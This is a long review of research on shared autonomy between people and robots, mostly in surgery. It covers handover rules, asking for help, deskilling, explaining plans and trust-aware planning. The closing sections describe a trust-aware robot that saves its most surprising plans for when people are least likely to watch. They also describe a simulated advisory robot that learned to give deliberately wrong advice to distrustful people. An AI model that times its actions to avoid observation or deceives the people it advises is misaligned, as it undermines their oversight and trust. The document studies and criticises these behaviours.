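Marinho and colleagues conclude that shared autonomy can improve an expert's accuracy, because it was significantly more accurate than working by hand. But the medians suggest that most of the improvement came from using the robot and very little from sharing control, since ordinary teleoperation was just as accurate. An overall test of the three methods also found no significant difference on any measure. The surgeons remarked that the light hardly needed moving during teleoperation, so the robot took over very little work when it moved the light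 for them. The manual method was also at a disadvantage because the surgeons had to work from a flat picture on a monitor, when they would normally look through a microscope.

Individual surgeons differed widely in ways the median forces don't show. One surgeon who worked quickly pressed with an average of 27 mN by hand, 219 mN in teleoperation and 180 mN with the shared light. A slower surgeon averaged 23 mN by hand, 17 mN in teleoperation and 15 mN with the shared light. Marinho and colleagues found that the robot exaggerated the habits each surgeon already had. A hospital that used the median to choose one method for everybody could choose poorly for some of its surgeons.

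The robot alone was the most accurate but took more than five times as long as a surgeon working by hand. It failed two of its seven trials, and the medians exclude those two. In the other five, the needle stopped short of the retina at eight of the 25 points. Bubbles and damage to the much-used model eye interfered with the robot's image processing. The team attributes these problems to the experimental set-up, but a real eye would interfere in other ways.

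The team also tested 12 engineering students, with four using each method for ten trials. Students with the shared light improved their accuracy faster than those working by hand, and their workload fell faster. They also found it easier to learn to do the task quickly than students who teleoperated both instruments. The three groups did not differ significantly in the level they would eventually reach, so sharing seems to have sped up learning without improving final performance.

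### Robots that control the camera

In keyhole surgery, somebody has to keep the camera pointed at the work. A surgeon using a da Vinci robot usually presses a pedal, stops her instruments, moves the camera with the same hand controls and then resumes operating. Without the robot, an assistant holds the camera and the surgeon gives instructions. Colan and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of robotic assistants, about 70% of which dealt with moving the camera. Most reported less work for the surgeon or a faster task, but all 32 used simulations, phantoms or animal tissue.

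Da Col, Caccianiga and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, had ten urologists build part of a new bladder from pig bowel twice, once with the usual camera controls and once with an automatic camera. It either followed one instrument or kept the midpoint between the two instruments centred, and it moved back for a wider view as they separated. The surgeon could stop the automatic camera with a pedal.

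The average time was 34 minutes with manual control and 33 with the automatic camera. The automatic camera significantly reduced the time that at least one instrument was out of view. It scored an average of 73 on the same 0–100 usability scale as in the King's College study, but opinions were closely related to experience.

| | Residents | Fellows | Attendings (the most senior) |
|---|---|---|---|
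| Change in total time with the automatic camera | 1 min 49 s shorter | 1 min 41 s shorter | 2 min 44 s longer |
| Change in time with an instrument out of view | 9 min 16 s shorter | 3 min 37 s shorter | 5 min 10 s shorter |
| Usability score | 91 | 73 | 57 |

The senior surgeons had a better view by the study's own measure but still took longer. Da Col and colleagues think the automatic camera disrupted habits that years of practice had made efficient. The instructions may also have contributed, because participants were told to interrupt the camera only if it gave a poor view. Unlike the clinicians with the red button, a senior surgeon could not choose her own way of working just because she preferred it. But with only ten surgeons in three groups, one or two people could account for much of the pattern.

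Other camera studies also report a good picture without showing that the operation improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, report that in tests on phantoms and pig tissue, their camera robot kept the work 35% closer to the centre of the picture than junior surgeons did, with 62% less shaking. Both figures measure only the picture. In *AutoCam*, by Banks, Moore and colleagues (2025), a robot arm carried an extra camera that kept its target in view 99.84% of the time. In a pilot study, six novices using that view did a training task about as well as they did with the ordinary camera.

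Two studies have tested camera assistance during operations on patients. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, used software without a robot. A novice assistant held the camera as usual, while the software predicted where the surgeon would work next and showed an enlarged view centred on that place on a second screen. Five surgeons removed 12 gallbladders with the second screen and 12 without it. With the second screen, they gave the assistant about three fewer spoken instructions while exposing the duct and artery, and about two fewer while separating the gallbladder from the liver. They also rated their workload lower, and measurements of brain activity and pupil size suggested the same reduction.

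The surgeons knew when they had the extra screen, which could have influenced their ratings but less easily explains the drop in spoken instructions. Like the arrows in the King's College study, the screen offered advice that a surgeon could use or ignore, but unlike with the arrows, she did not have to translate it into a hand movement. If the software chose the wrong place, she could look back at the original picture.

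The other study used the Maestro, a robot that stands beside the surgeon and holds the camera and a grasper. It has an optional automatic camera. *Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Azagury, Mercoli and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 gallbladder operations that used the Maestro with the 79 that the same two surgeons had done just before it arrived. The average time was 29.0 minutes in both groups, and two patients in each had complications. The times varied 35% less with the robot, which would make a day's operations easier to schedule.

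The robot may not have caused that difference. The surgeons did not assign patients to the two groups at random, several unusually long operations widened the spread in the earlier group, and nobody formally graded how difficult each case was. The study also does not separate operations in which the surgeon used the automatic camera from those in which the robot held the camera still.

### Where the studies agree

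Experienced people gained little in speed or success when a machine took over part of a job they could already do with a robot, as with the guidewire, the light in the eye and the da Vinci camera. Less experienced people seem to gain more, as the residents and the engineering students did, and Colan and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their review. A study that reports only "no difference" may have averaged together beginners who benefited and experts who were slowed down.

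People also tended to prefer help that they could start, stop or ignore without losing their place. The red button allowed this, while AI advance took control of the pace away from the clinician. Preferences still differ between people. Colan and colleagues found that matching a robot's behaviour to the individual surgeon was the most common difficulty, arising in 20 of the 32 studies. In the King's College study, the clinicians who ranked delegation first and the one who ranked it last were all consultants, so seniority alone does not predict who will like it.

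None of this evidence shows that one level of autonomy is best for a whole operation. The October 2026 review *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* draws on 60 publications and considers autonomy separately for six tasks in a bowel examination: moving the instrument forward, inspecting the lining, finding growths, judging what they are, treating them and writing the report. Randomised trials support software that highlights possible growths, with the doctor confirming each one. Robots that propel the instrument through the bowel have been tested only in laboratories and small early studies, so they need closer supervision and a doctor ready to take over by hand.

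The review also considers human oversight an insufficient safeguard, because a doctor can rescue a failing system only if she notices the failure and still has the skill to do the task herself. The King's College specialists could recover a wire from the wrong artery because most had spent years steering wires by hand. A clinician who had learned mainly by holding down the red button might not be able to do so.

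## When should control pass between the robot and the person?

A surgeon can make up for a robot's failure only if she takes over in time. She may decide when to do that, the robot may prompt her to take over, or the designers may let either of them switch control.

### Who starts a handover

When only the person can switch control, she has to watch the robot constantly. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) calls this a large burden, because she also has to predict what the robot will do next. In the King's College study, the clinicians with the red button chose when to delegate, but steering the wire was their only job.

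If the robot is responsible for asking for help, the person can attend to something else until it does, provided it can detect when it is in trouble. There may be nobody watching if it misses a failure, and requests that come too often interrupt the person's other work unnecessarily.

When either the person or the software may switch control, the software can also take over from a person who is struggling. But this can surprise her, since the tool may stop following her hand, or start following it again, at a moment she did not choose. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of such switching in which 20 people sent a simulated rescue robot to find a victim and return. They could drive it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive itself. For ten of them, the software could also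 switch between the two modes when the robot moved much more slowly than a route planner predicted.

The engineers announced every switch with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. Over five runs, the ten people who shared the switching came to trust the robot more, and their rating of how well they and the robot understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8 out of 5. Those who reported better understanding finished faster. But the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or understanding, so the experiment does not show that shared switching is better. A badly timed switch also delays a rescue robot by only a few seconds. In surgery, it might be safer to let the robot stop by itself but not let it take the instruments from the surgeon without her consent.

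### A rule for handing over

Whoever starts the handover, it is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. Let C be the cost of a failure, p_R the robot's chance of failing if it continues, p_P the person's chance of failing if she takes over, and K the cost of interrupting her. The robot should hand over when

p_R × C > p_P × C + K

Dividing by C gives the risk at which it should ask:

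p_R > p_P + K/C

Suppose a failure does 100 units of harm, the surgeon fails 1% of the time and an interruption does 2 units of harm. Handing over has an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 + 2 = 3 units, so the robot should ask the surgeon to take over once its failure risk passes 3%. At a risk of 2%, it should carry on, even though it is twice as likely to fail as she is, because handing over would prevent 1 unit of expected harm but add 2.

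The threshold moves with the surgeon's condition and with what is at stake.

| Situation | Surgeon's failure risk | Cost of interrupting | Cost of failure | Robot should ask above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested and following the work | 1% | 2 | 100 | 3% |
| Tired | 4% | 2 | 100 | 6% |
| Has lost track of the scene | 10% | 2 | 100 | 12% |
| Rested, but busy with a bleeding vessel | 1% | 15 | 100 | 16% |
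| Rested, with a much worse failure possible | 1% | 2 | 1,000 | 1.2% |

Although the robot is no safer when the surgeon is tired, it should ask her for help later than it would if she were rested, because her help is worth less. If she has lost track and the robot's risk is 11%, the robot should continue under the rule, but both choices are poor and continuing is only the less bad one.

A pause can be better than either. Suppose the robot can hold still while she studies the picture, the delay counts as a loss of 1, and her risk falls from 10% back to 1%. The expected loss from a handover is now 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the robot should ask at 4% instead of 12%. Engine repair nearly always allows a pause, but surgery sometimes does not.

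By the same reasoning, if K is the same for switching back, the robot should resume only when its risk is below p_P − K/C. With the tired surgeon, it would ask for help above 6% and offer to resume below 2%. Between those values, control stays where it is, which keeps it from switching repeatedly. With the rested surgeon, the lower limit is negative, so reducing errors is never enough reason for the robot to interrupt her and take the task back.

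A robot that takes a task back from a person may also have no record of what the person changed. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, describes this problem in a robot designed for maintenance work in space. The robot removed a cover, changed a battery and tightened bolts, while a person did the steps it could not manage. It signalled when it needed help and waited safely, but by the time it resumed, the person might have forgotten a fastener or left a tool at a slightly different angle. The team therefore had the robot look for an object again before using it if the last sighting was old or a step had failed. For the same reason, an engine-repair robot would need to scan a blade again if a technician had touched it.

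### A robot that asks for help with soft tissue

The rule assumes that the robot can estimate its own chance of failure. Thompson and colleagues tested a way of estimating when a research version of the da Vinci was likely to fail at pulling a piece of tissue into a given shape. A neural network compared the current shape with the goal and proposed the next movement. It had learned only from simulations of a soft box, so it could easily fail on real tissue. In preliminary trials it succeeded in all 20 attempts on familiar problems, but in only 1 of 15 when the grasp was poor, the tissue had an unfamiliar shape or the goal required a sequence of different movements.

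The team trained five copies of the network on the same examples, each with different random starting values. The robot followed the average of their proposals, and the software measured how much they disagreed. The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better predictor, because disagreement tended to fall more sharply when the robot was going to succeed. If disagreement did not fall far enough, the robot asked for help and a person finished the task by teleoperation.

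After setting the cut-offs on 30 trials, the team ran 40 more on chicken and beef. The robot alone would have failed in 21 of them.

| Signal that triggers a request | Failures caught, out of 21 | Failures missed | False alarms, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about position | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Disagreement about angle | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Either signal | 20 | 1 | 9 |

With either signal used alone, the person and robot together succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 47.5% for the robot without help, because the person finished the tasks that the robot would have failed. Thompson and colleagues report that the position signal allowed autonomous work in 78.9% of trials, but that figure covers only the 19 trials in which the robot needed no help. With that signal, the robot succeeded by itself in 15 of all 40 trials, or 37.5%.

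The losses in the constructed example can help to choose between the signals. Each missed failure is a loss of 100, and each request is a loss of 3, which includes the interruption and the surgeon's own small risk. The total loss would be 2 × 100 + 23 × 3 = 269 with the position signal and 1 × 100 + 29 × 3 = 187 with both signals. The extra false alarms are therefore worth accepting unless the loss from an interruption is more than about 16. However, the difference depends on a single missed failure. A surgeon who did all 40 tasks herself would lose only 40 × 1 = 40, so a robot this unreliable would make sense only if her time were very valuable.

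The missed failures are the most worrying result, because the robot carried on without any warning. All five copies learned from the same simulated examples, so they may all make the same mistake. The test also used only the change after the first movement, so trouble that began later, such as a slipping grasp, might need another check.

The cut-offs did not always suit a new task either. In ten trials of a two-handed task, only one request was necessary. The angle signal produced just that request, while the position signal produced seven.

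Neither signal gives a failure probability that a designer could compare directly with 3%. Converting either signal into a probability would take far more than 40 trials, because a robot with a true failure risk of 3% has about a 30% chance of completing 40 tasks without a failure (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30).

### Choosing a good moment to ask

A robot's request for help also has to fit around whatever else the person is doing. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), people kept a cursor on a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The robot succeeded in 96% of easy collections and 75% of hard ones. It could try alone or ask the person to steer, and the person could interrupt it.

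The scoring largely explains when the robot should ask. A successful attempt earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request earned 1 and an interruption earned nothing. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object had a 75% chance of success, so it was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than asking. If the person was more than 20% likely to interrupt, the attempt was worth less than 1 point on average and asking was better.

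The researchers used data from 11 students to model when people interrupt, then calculated a policy that accounted for both this model and the ball game. Under this policy, the robot never asked about easy objects. It asked about hard ones when the person's trust seemed low or when they seemed to be neglecting the ball, probably because they were watching the robot. Five people tried this policy and one in which the robot never asked. With requests, the median score was 65.75 rather than 57, and there were 16 interruptions in total rather than 23.

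Five people are too few to settle how often a robot should ask, but the experiment suggests that a robot may do better to ask when the person is about to interrupt anyway, which the simple rule leaves out. After asking, the robot stood still until the person was ready, so people could finish with the ball first. A surgeon could benefit from the same wait during a row of stitches, but not during heavy bleeding.

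### Experts and novices as supervisors

The person's failure risk, p_P, depends on who the person is, and people may judge their own risk poorly. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics and five had substantial experience. Everyone saw the same recorded run and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

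Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped moving. Experts gave it more time to free itself and were better at pointing it away from the obstacle when they intervened. The robot explored more after experts intervened than after novices did. On average, the novices' help was no better than leaving the robot alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any human help.

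The novices were still as confident as the experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8. The intermediate group averaged only 4.2, although their interventions worked better than the novices'. Only 19 people answered this question, seven of them novices, so the averages are rough, but they are a good reason to estimate p_P from measured performance instead of asking people how sure they feel.

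Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. Novices seemed especially keen on this, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. A request would spare novices from having to judge whether a motionless robot was stuck, but it would not help them choose a better way out.

These results apply only partly to surgeons. A surgeon using a new robot knows the anatomy well but may not know how the robot behaves when it has difficulty. She might therefore interrupt too early, as the novices did, and still make a good correction. Waiting is also riskier near an artery than in a tunnel, where a stuck robot can usually be left for a while. The study had only five experts, and it allowed only one intervention per tunnel, so no one could correct a poor first attempt. Its lesson about confidence probably applies most directly to trainees, who may know neither the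 robot nor the operation well.

### Why a watcher is slow to take over

Even an expert may perform badly in the first seconds after a handover. A surgeon who has only been watching has to find the instrument, work out what the robot was attempting and decide what to do before she can move safely. If this takes six seconds, an instrument moving at 5 mm a second would travel 30 mm. The robot should therefore either stop before requesting a handover or estimate its risk over the next six seconds, not just now.

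Chiou and colleagues cite the "irony of automation" from a 1983 paper by Bainbridge. Automation can reduce people's attention and awareness of the situation, yet leave them with the problems that are too difficult for the machine. A surgeon's average failure rate is therefore probably too low a value for p_P. If she fails in 1% of all stitches, she may fail in a much larger share of those the robot hands over, because they are the difficult ones and she takes over with less awareness of the situation.

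*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a 2026 British Society of Echocardiography position statement on heart scans, warns of "operator's dropout", in which people who do not have to stay engaged with the software may make more errors than those who intervene regularly. This is a reason to have the surgeon make small decisions during a task delegated to the robot, such as approving each stitch, although every approval is an interruption.

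A display can help people find out faster what has happened. The maintenance robot's operators had a checklist that showed each step, who was responsible for it, whether it had succeeded, and the expected and actual results. A surgeon or technician returning to the job could use such a list to see what the robot had finished and where it had stopped.

### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Lost skill would take much longer to recover than lost awareness, which may return in seconds. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before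 its introduction and the three months after, when the same doctors were using it on other days.

The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

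Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less attentive without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI helped. If that is the cause, the doctors may have lost a habit of searching rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma.

The fall in detection rates may have had causes other than exposure to AI. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the study did not record. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after, including those that used it. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the study had no data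 on inspection time. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those high rates were partly due to chance.

In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the earlier rate without it, so lost skill is a less complete explanation. Reduced attention could have lowered detection both with and without AI, but so could a change in patients or workload. In a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the Polish researchers called their own study hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

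A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm. Experienced doctors found such growths in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between before and after almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

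Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of attention among the Norwegian doctors might have worn off. The Norwegian trial also could not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval included a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. The inexperienced doctors had many months of extra practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

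Beginners might even gain from training with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors.

All this evidence concerns finding growths on a screen. A surgeon who delegates stitching loses practice with both her hands and her eyes, so the colonoscopy results cannot show how quickly she would lose the skill to take over. There seems to be no comparable study of engine technicians. Specialists must complete a yearly quota of repairs to keep a boreblending licence, which should protect their skill if they do those repairs by hand. If repairs through the robot also counted, a specialist could keep the licence with little practice using the hand tools.

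The handover rule could make a loss of skill worse. If a surgeon's failure risk rises from 1% to 5% through lack of practice, the robot's threshold for asking rises from 3% to 7%. It then asks less often, and she gets even less practice. Each decision may be correct for the current patient while making her less able to help a later one. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. A surgeon would then do by hand some stitches that the robot could have done, preferably easy ones or ones on a phantom.

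## What should a planning system do when its best plan surprises the person?

A surgeon may stop a robot that is working well because she doesn't understand its plan. She then loses the benefit of the planning system without making the patient safer. But a surprising plan may also be wrong, so designers can't simply discourage her from stopping the robot.

### Two models of one job

A planning system works from a model of the task, which lists the starting state, the goal and the possible actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. The person has her own, less formal model, which includes her beliefs about what the robot can do. Where the models differ, the best plan in one can look wasteful or even impossible in the other.

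*Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (Ginesi, Meli and colleagues, 2020) describes a research version of the da Vinci that had to put coloured rings on pegs of the same colour, an exercise surgeons use for practice. In one test, rings already occupied the coloured pegs, so the robot began by moving a ring to a grey peg. An observer who hadn't noticed the occupied pegs might have thought the robot had confused the colours.

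Engine repair seems to have no published example, but it is easy to construct one from boreblending. Suppose a blade has two dents and the technician expects the robot to grind the near one first. She thinks this order will take 20 minutes and the reverse 22, because the tool has further to travel. The software starts with the far dent. Its model contains two facts that hers lacks:

- Only a fresh tool can grind the far dent without stalling, so starting with the near one would require a ten-minute tool change.
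- The final measurement takes three minutes longer than she thinks.

Her order would really take 33 minutes, and the robot's takes 25.

An explicable plan is one that matches what the person expects. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores each plan's explicability by its distance from the nearest plan the person would expect. This distance is often the difference in cost between the two plans, according to the person's model. The robot's order looks two minutes slower to the technician than the order she expects, so it scores −2. A plan she fully expects scores 0.

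### Follow, explain or trust

The software can follow the plan the person expects instead of its own best plan. In the blade example, this takes eight extra minutes, but the technician has no reason to interrupt. Sometimes the expected plan is impossible, as it was with the occupied pegs.

The system can also carry out its best plan and explain it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model. The software looks for facts to tell her that would make the robot's plan the best one in her model too. In one of the paper's examples, the missing fact is that a robot must tuck in its hand before moving between two places.

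A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of facts that achieves this. For the blade, it is only the fact about the fresh tool. Once the technician knows that, she estimates 30 minutes for her own order and 22 for the robot's. The software leaves out the slow measurement because it adds three minutes to both orders and so cannot change her preference. The two models still differ afterwards, but not in a way that affects this choice.

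Learning another true fact can overturn a minimal explanation. Suppose the technician later hears that changing the tool takes only one minute. Her own order now seems to take 21 minutes and looks better again, until she learns that the robot must spend nine minutes rescanning the blade after a tool change. A later paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), therefore also considers minimally monotonic explanations, which are the shortest ones that no further true fact can overturn, though they may take longer to give.

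Both kinds of explanation require the software to know what the person believes. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a method for when it doesn't. The robot offers an explanation, the person responds, and the software uses her response to improve its estimate of her model before trying again. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) instead infers the person's model from her actions in a cooking game. If she reaches for a lettuce when the best joint plan requires a plate, the software calculates the probability that she is following the same plan as the robot, and gives an explanation only if it falls below a threshold. If she takes the lettuce anyway, the software makes a new plan around her choice. The explanations improved the teamwork and people's opinion of the robot.

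An explanation also has to address the person's question. The arrows that clinicians disliked in the King's College study did not do this. A surgeon who wonders why the robot is going around a vessel needs the reason for the detour rather than the angle of the next joint.

The system's remaining option is to carry out its best plan without explanation and rely on the person's trust. She may not be watching, or she may see something odd and let the robot continue because it has done well before.

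### When is an explanation worth the time?

Suppose the best plan takes 10 minutes and the plan the person expects takes 14. An explanation takes 2 minutes and always convinces her. If she halts the robot, the interruption adds 15 minutes.

| Response | Calculation | 40% chance of a halt | 5% chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expected plan | 14 | 14 min | 14 min |
| Explain, then follow the best plan | 10 + 2 | 12 min | 12 min |
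| Follow the best plan silently | 10 + chance × 15 | 16 min | 10.75 min |

Explaining is best when the chance of a halt is 40%, and acting silently is best when it is 5%. The two options are equally good when the chance is 2/15, or about 13%.

The chance of a halt depends on how often the person watches and how often she stops a surprising plan she sees. If she watches 80% of the time and stops half of the surprising plans she sees, the chance is 40%. If growing trust leads her to watch only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 5%. In this example, greater trust saves time by reducing halts, even though the plan and the robot are the same.

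The table covers a single job, so it may understate the benefit of explaining. If the same surprise comes up every day and the person remembers the reason, she needs the explanation only once. At a 5% chance of a halt, staying silent loses an average of 0.75 minutes a job, so a two-minute explanation saves time overall by the third job.

### The halt was also a safeguard

This section has so far assumed that the software's best plan really is the best, but the software's model may be wrong. A camera may have missed a vessel, or a technician may have fitted a different tool from the one in the software's records. In those cases, the person's surprise is useful evidence of the error, and stopping may prevent serious harm.

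Suppose 2% of surprising plans are wrong, and letting a wrong one run does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes. Suppose also that the person is as likely to halt a right plan as a wrong one, and that the expected plan is safe.

| Response | Time and interruptions | Expected harm from wrong plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expected plan | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Act silently, 40% chance of a halt | 16 | 12 | 28 |
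| Act silently, 5% chance of a halt | 10.75 | 19 | 29.75 |
| Explain, and she accepts without checking | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Explain, and she catches half of the wrong plans | About 12 | 10 | About 22 |

The ranking has changed completely, and the slow, familiar plan is now best. Silence is slightly better with a watchful person than with a trusting one. The worst response is an explanation that only persuades the person, because it removes the last chance that she will stop the plan. An explanation that helps her find mistakes is much better.

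The 2% and the 1,000 minutes are invented, and a surgeon who could tell good plans from bad would do better than the table suggests. But the example shows why designers should not count every halt as wasted time. It is also a reason for the system to explain its plans with facts the person can check. The surgeon can check "that peg is occupied" by looking at the peg, but she has no such way to check "this route is optimal".

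Much of the research on explaining plans assumes that the robot's model is correct. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes this assumption, under which an explanation amounts to asking the person to change her own model. It adds that an explanation may also reveal an error in the robot's model, which someone can then report. In surgery, revealing such errors may be the most valuable use of an explanation.

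### An experiment with trust-aware planning

For repeated jobs, the costs in the first example suggest following the expected plan while trust is low, then switching to the best plan once the person has stopped watching closely. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) turns this idea into a mathematical model, first circulated in 2021.

The model divides trust into four levels. If the robot follows a fully expected plan, trust rises by one level. If it follows a surprising plan while the person isn't watching, she learns only that the robot reached its goal, and her trust rises. If she is watching, her trust may stay the same or fall, and a more surprising plan makes a fall more likely. For each level, the software chooses the type of plan that minimises the expected cost over a long series of jobs. Under most of the settings the researchers tried, it chose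 the expected plan at the two lower levels and its own best plan at the two higher ones.

To test the strategy, they recruited 79 people, nearly all of them computer science and engineering students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. The robot moved around a map to reach a place or deliver coffee. In each round, participants could either watch the robot and stop it if they wished, or label pictures for extra points.

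| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Robot reaches its goal | +100 |
| Participant labels pictures instead of watching | +100 |
| Participant watches and stops the robot for doing something wrong | +50 |
| Robot fails | −200 |

The participants' map differed from the robot's, so in three of the four tasks the robot's best route looked impossible to them. After each round, the participants used a four-question survey to rate their trust, and their answers determined the robot's next task. The researchers compared four groups.

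| Robot's behaviour | People assigned | Average trust after the last round (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware: expected plan at low trust, best plan at high trust | 24 | 0.74 |
| Always the expected plan | 18 | Not stated; rose at least as fast as in the trust-aware group |
| Expected or best plan at random | 20 | 0.55 |
| Always the best plan | 17 | 0.39 |

By the end, participants trusted the trust-aware robot significantly more than the random one or the one that always took its best route. The average total cost, which counted both the robot's actions and the time participants spent watching, was 156 in the trust-aware group and 3,170 in the group that always saw the expected plan.

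Much of that difference in cost comes from the task for the highest trust level, where the researchers set the cost of the expected route at 500 and that of the best route at 19. Six rounds of that task by the expected route would account for 3,000 of the 3,170. The reported test statistic for the difference, 9.63, is also too large for the spread of the results, which would give a value nearer 3. The trust-aware robot probably did cost less, but the size of the saving is a poor guide to other jobs.

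The results on trust are more informative, although they come from a selected group. The researchers excluded anyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they judged that these people had seen too little of it. Their statistics imply that about 52 of the 79 remained. This rule probably removed some of the people who trusted the robot most from the start.

The robot's map was also always correct, so anyone who stopped it was making a mistake. The experiment could therefore measure the harm from stopping the robot but not the harm that stopping it might have prevented. The researchers fitted a model to the other three groups and estimated that participants watched in about 72% of rounds at the lowest trust level and 23% at the highest. A trust-aware robot therefore takes its most surprising routes when people are least likely to be watching. Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge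 that this is acceptable only if the robot's model is right. If it may be wrong, they suggest heavily penalizing failures that nobody observes, so that the robot does not build more trust than it deserves.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt argue in their 2026 chapter that teams should keep trust good enough for the current task. They call this "trust satisficing" and contrast it with repairing trust after something goes wrong. How much trust is enough depends on the situation. A surgeon may trust a robot enough to let it set stitches in an unexpected order, but not enough to let it take an unexpected route past an artery, even if her opinion of the robot is the same in both cases.

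If trust is too low for the task, the robot can try to raise it, or the person can take more control and so need less trust. If the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, it can warn the person about its limits so that they trust it less. None of the responses in Zahedi and Sreedharan's model gives the person more control. In the operating room, the robot might give the surgeon more control by showing her the unexpected route and letting her approve it one step at a time.

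Webb and Hunt recommend deciding before a mission which conditions will change the robot's level of autonomy. A surgical team could likewise agree beforehand which surprising plans the robot may carry out silently, which it must explain and which require approval. Agreeing in advance seems wiser than relying on explanations to repair trust afterwards, because in the research Webb and Hunt review, explanations were less effective after a serious breach.

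Their framework is an outline for search and rescue, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It also depends on estimating trust from behaviour during the job. In one of their experiments, with 22 people, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person and a robot moved in step. For a surgeon sitting at a console, the system would need some other measure.

### Is it manipulation to steer someone's trust?

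A trust-aware robot behaves conventionally until people trust it, then behaves unconventionally, which can sound like deception. The written instructions in the 2023 experiment told participants to expect the shortest path and did not mention that the robot's behaviour would depend on their trust.

The robot also gives people the wrong kind of evidence. By following expected plans, it shows that it can carry out familiar plans, but it then uses the resulting trust to get people to accept unfamiliar ones.

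*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reports a more blatant form of manipulation in a simulation. A robot scanned 15 sites for threats and advised a simulated person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. Correct advice raised trust, and wrong advice lowered it by twice as much. The software was designed only to save time and prevent injury.

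The result depended on what the software assumed about distrustful people. If it assumed they would ignore the advice and use their own judgement, it advised them honestly. If it assumed they would do the opposite of whatever it recommended, its best policy at low trust was to recommend the wrong thing. The person would then do the right thing, and the bad advice would keep trust low, so the same policy would work at the next site. Nobody had programmed the robot to deceive, but it was rewarded for the result regardless of how it achieved it.

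Guo and colleagues corrected most of this manipulation by adding a reward for gaining trust, which the robot earned only when its advice proved right. The reward shrank over time, and the robot still manipulated people at the last site, when it had no future trust to gain. Honesty also lowered the average score when an accurate robot advised simulated people who began with low trust and reversed its advice. The score fell from −768 to −833, where closer to zero is better, while final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35.

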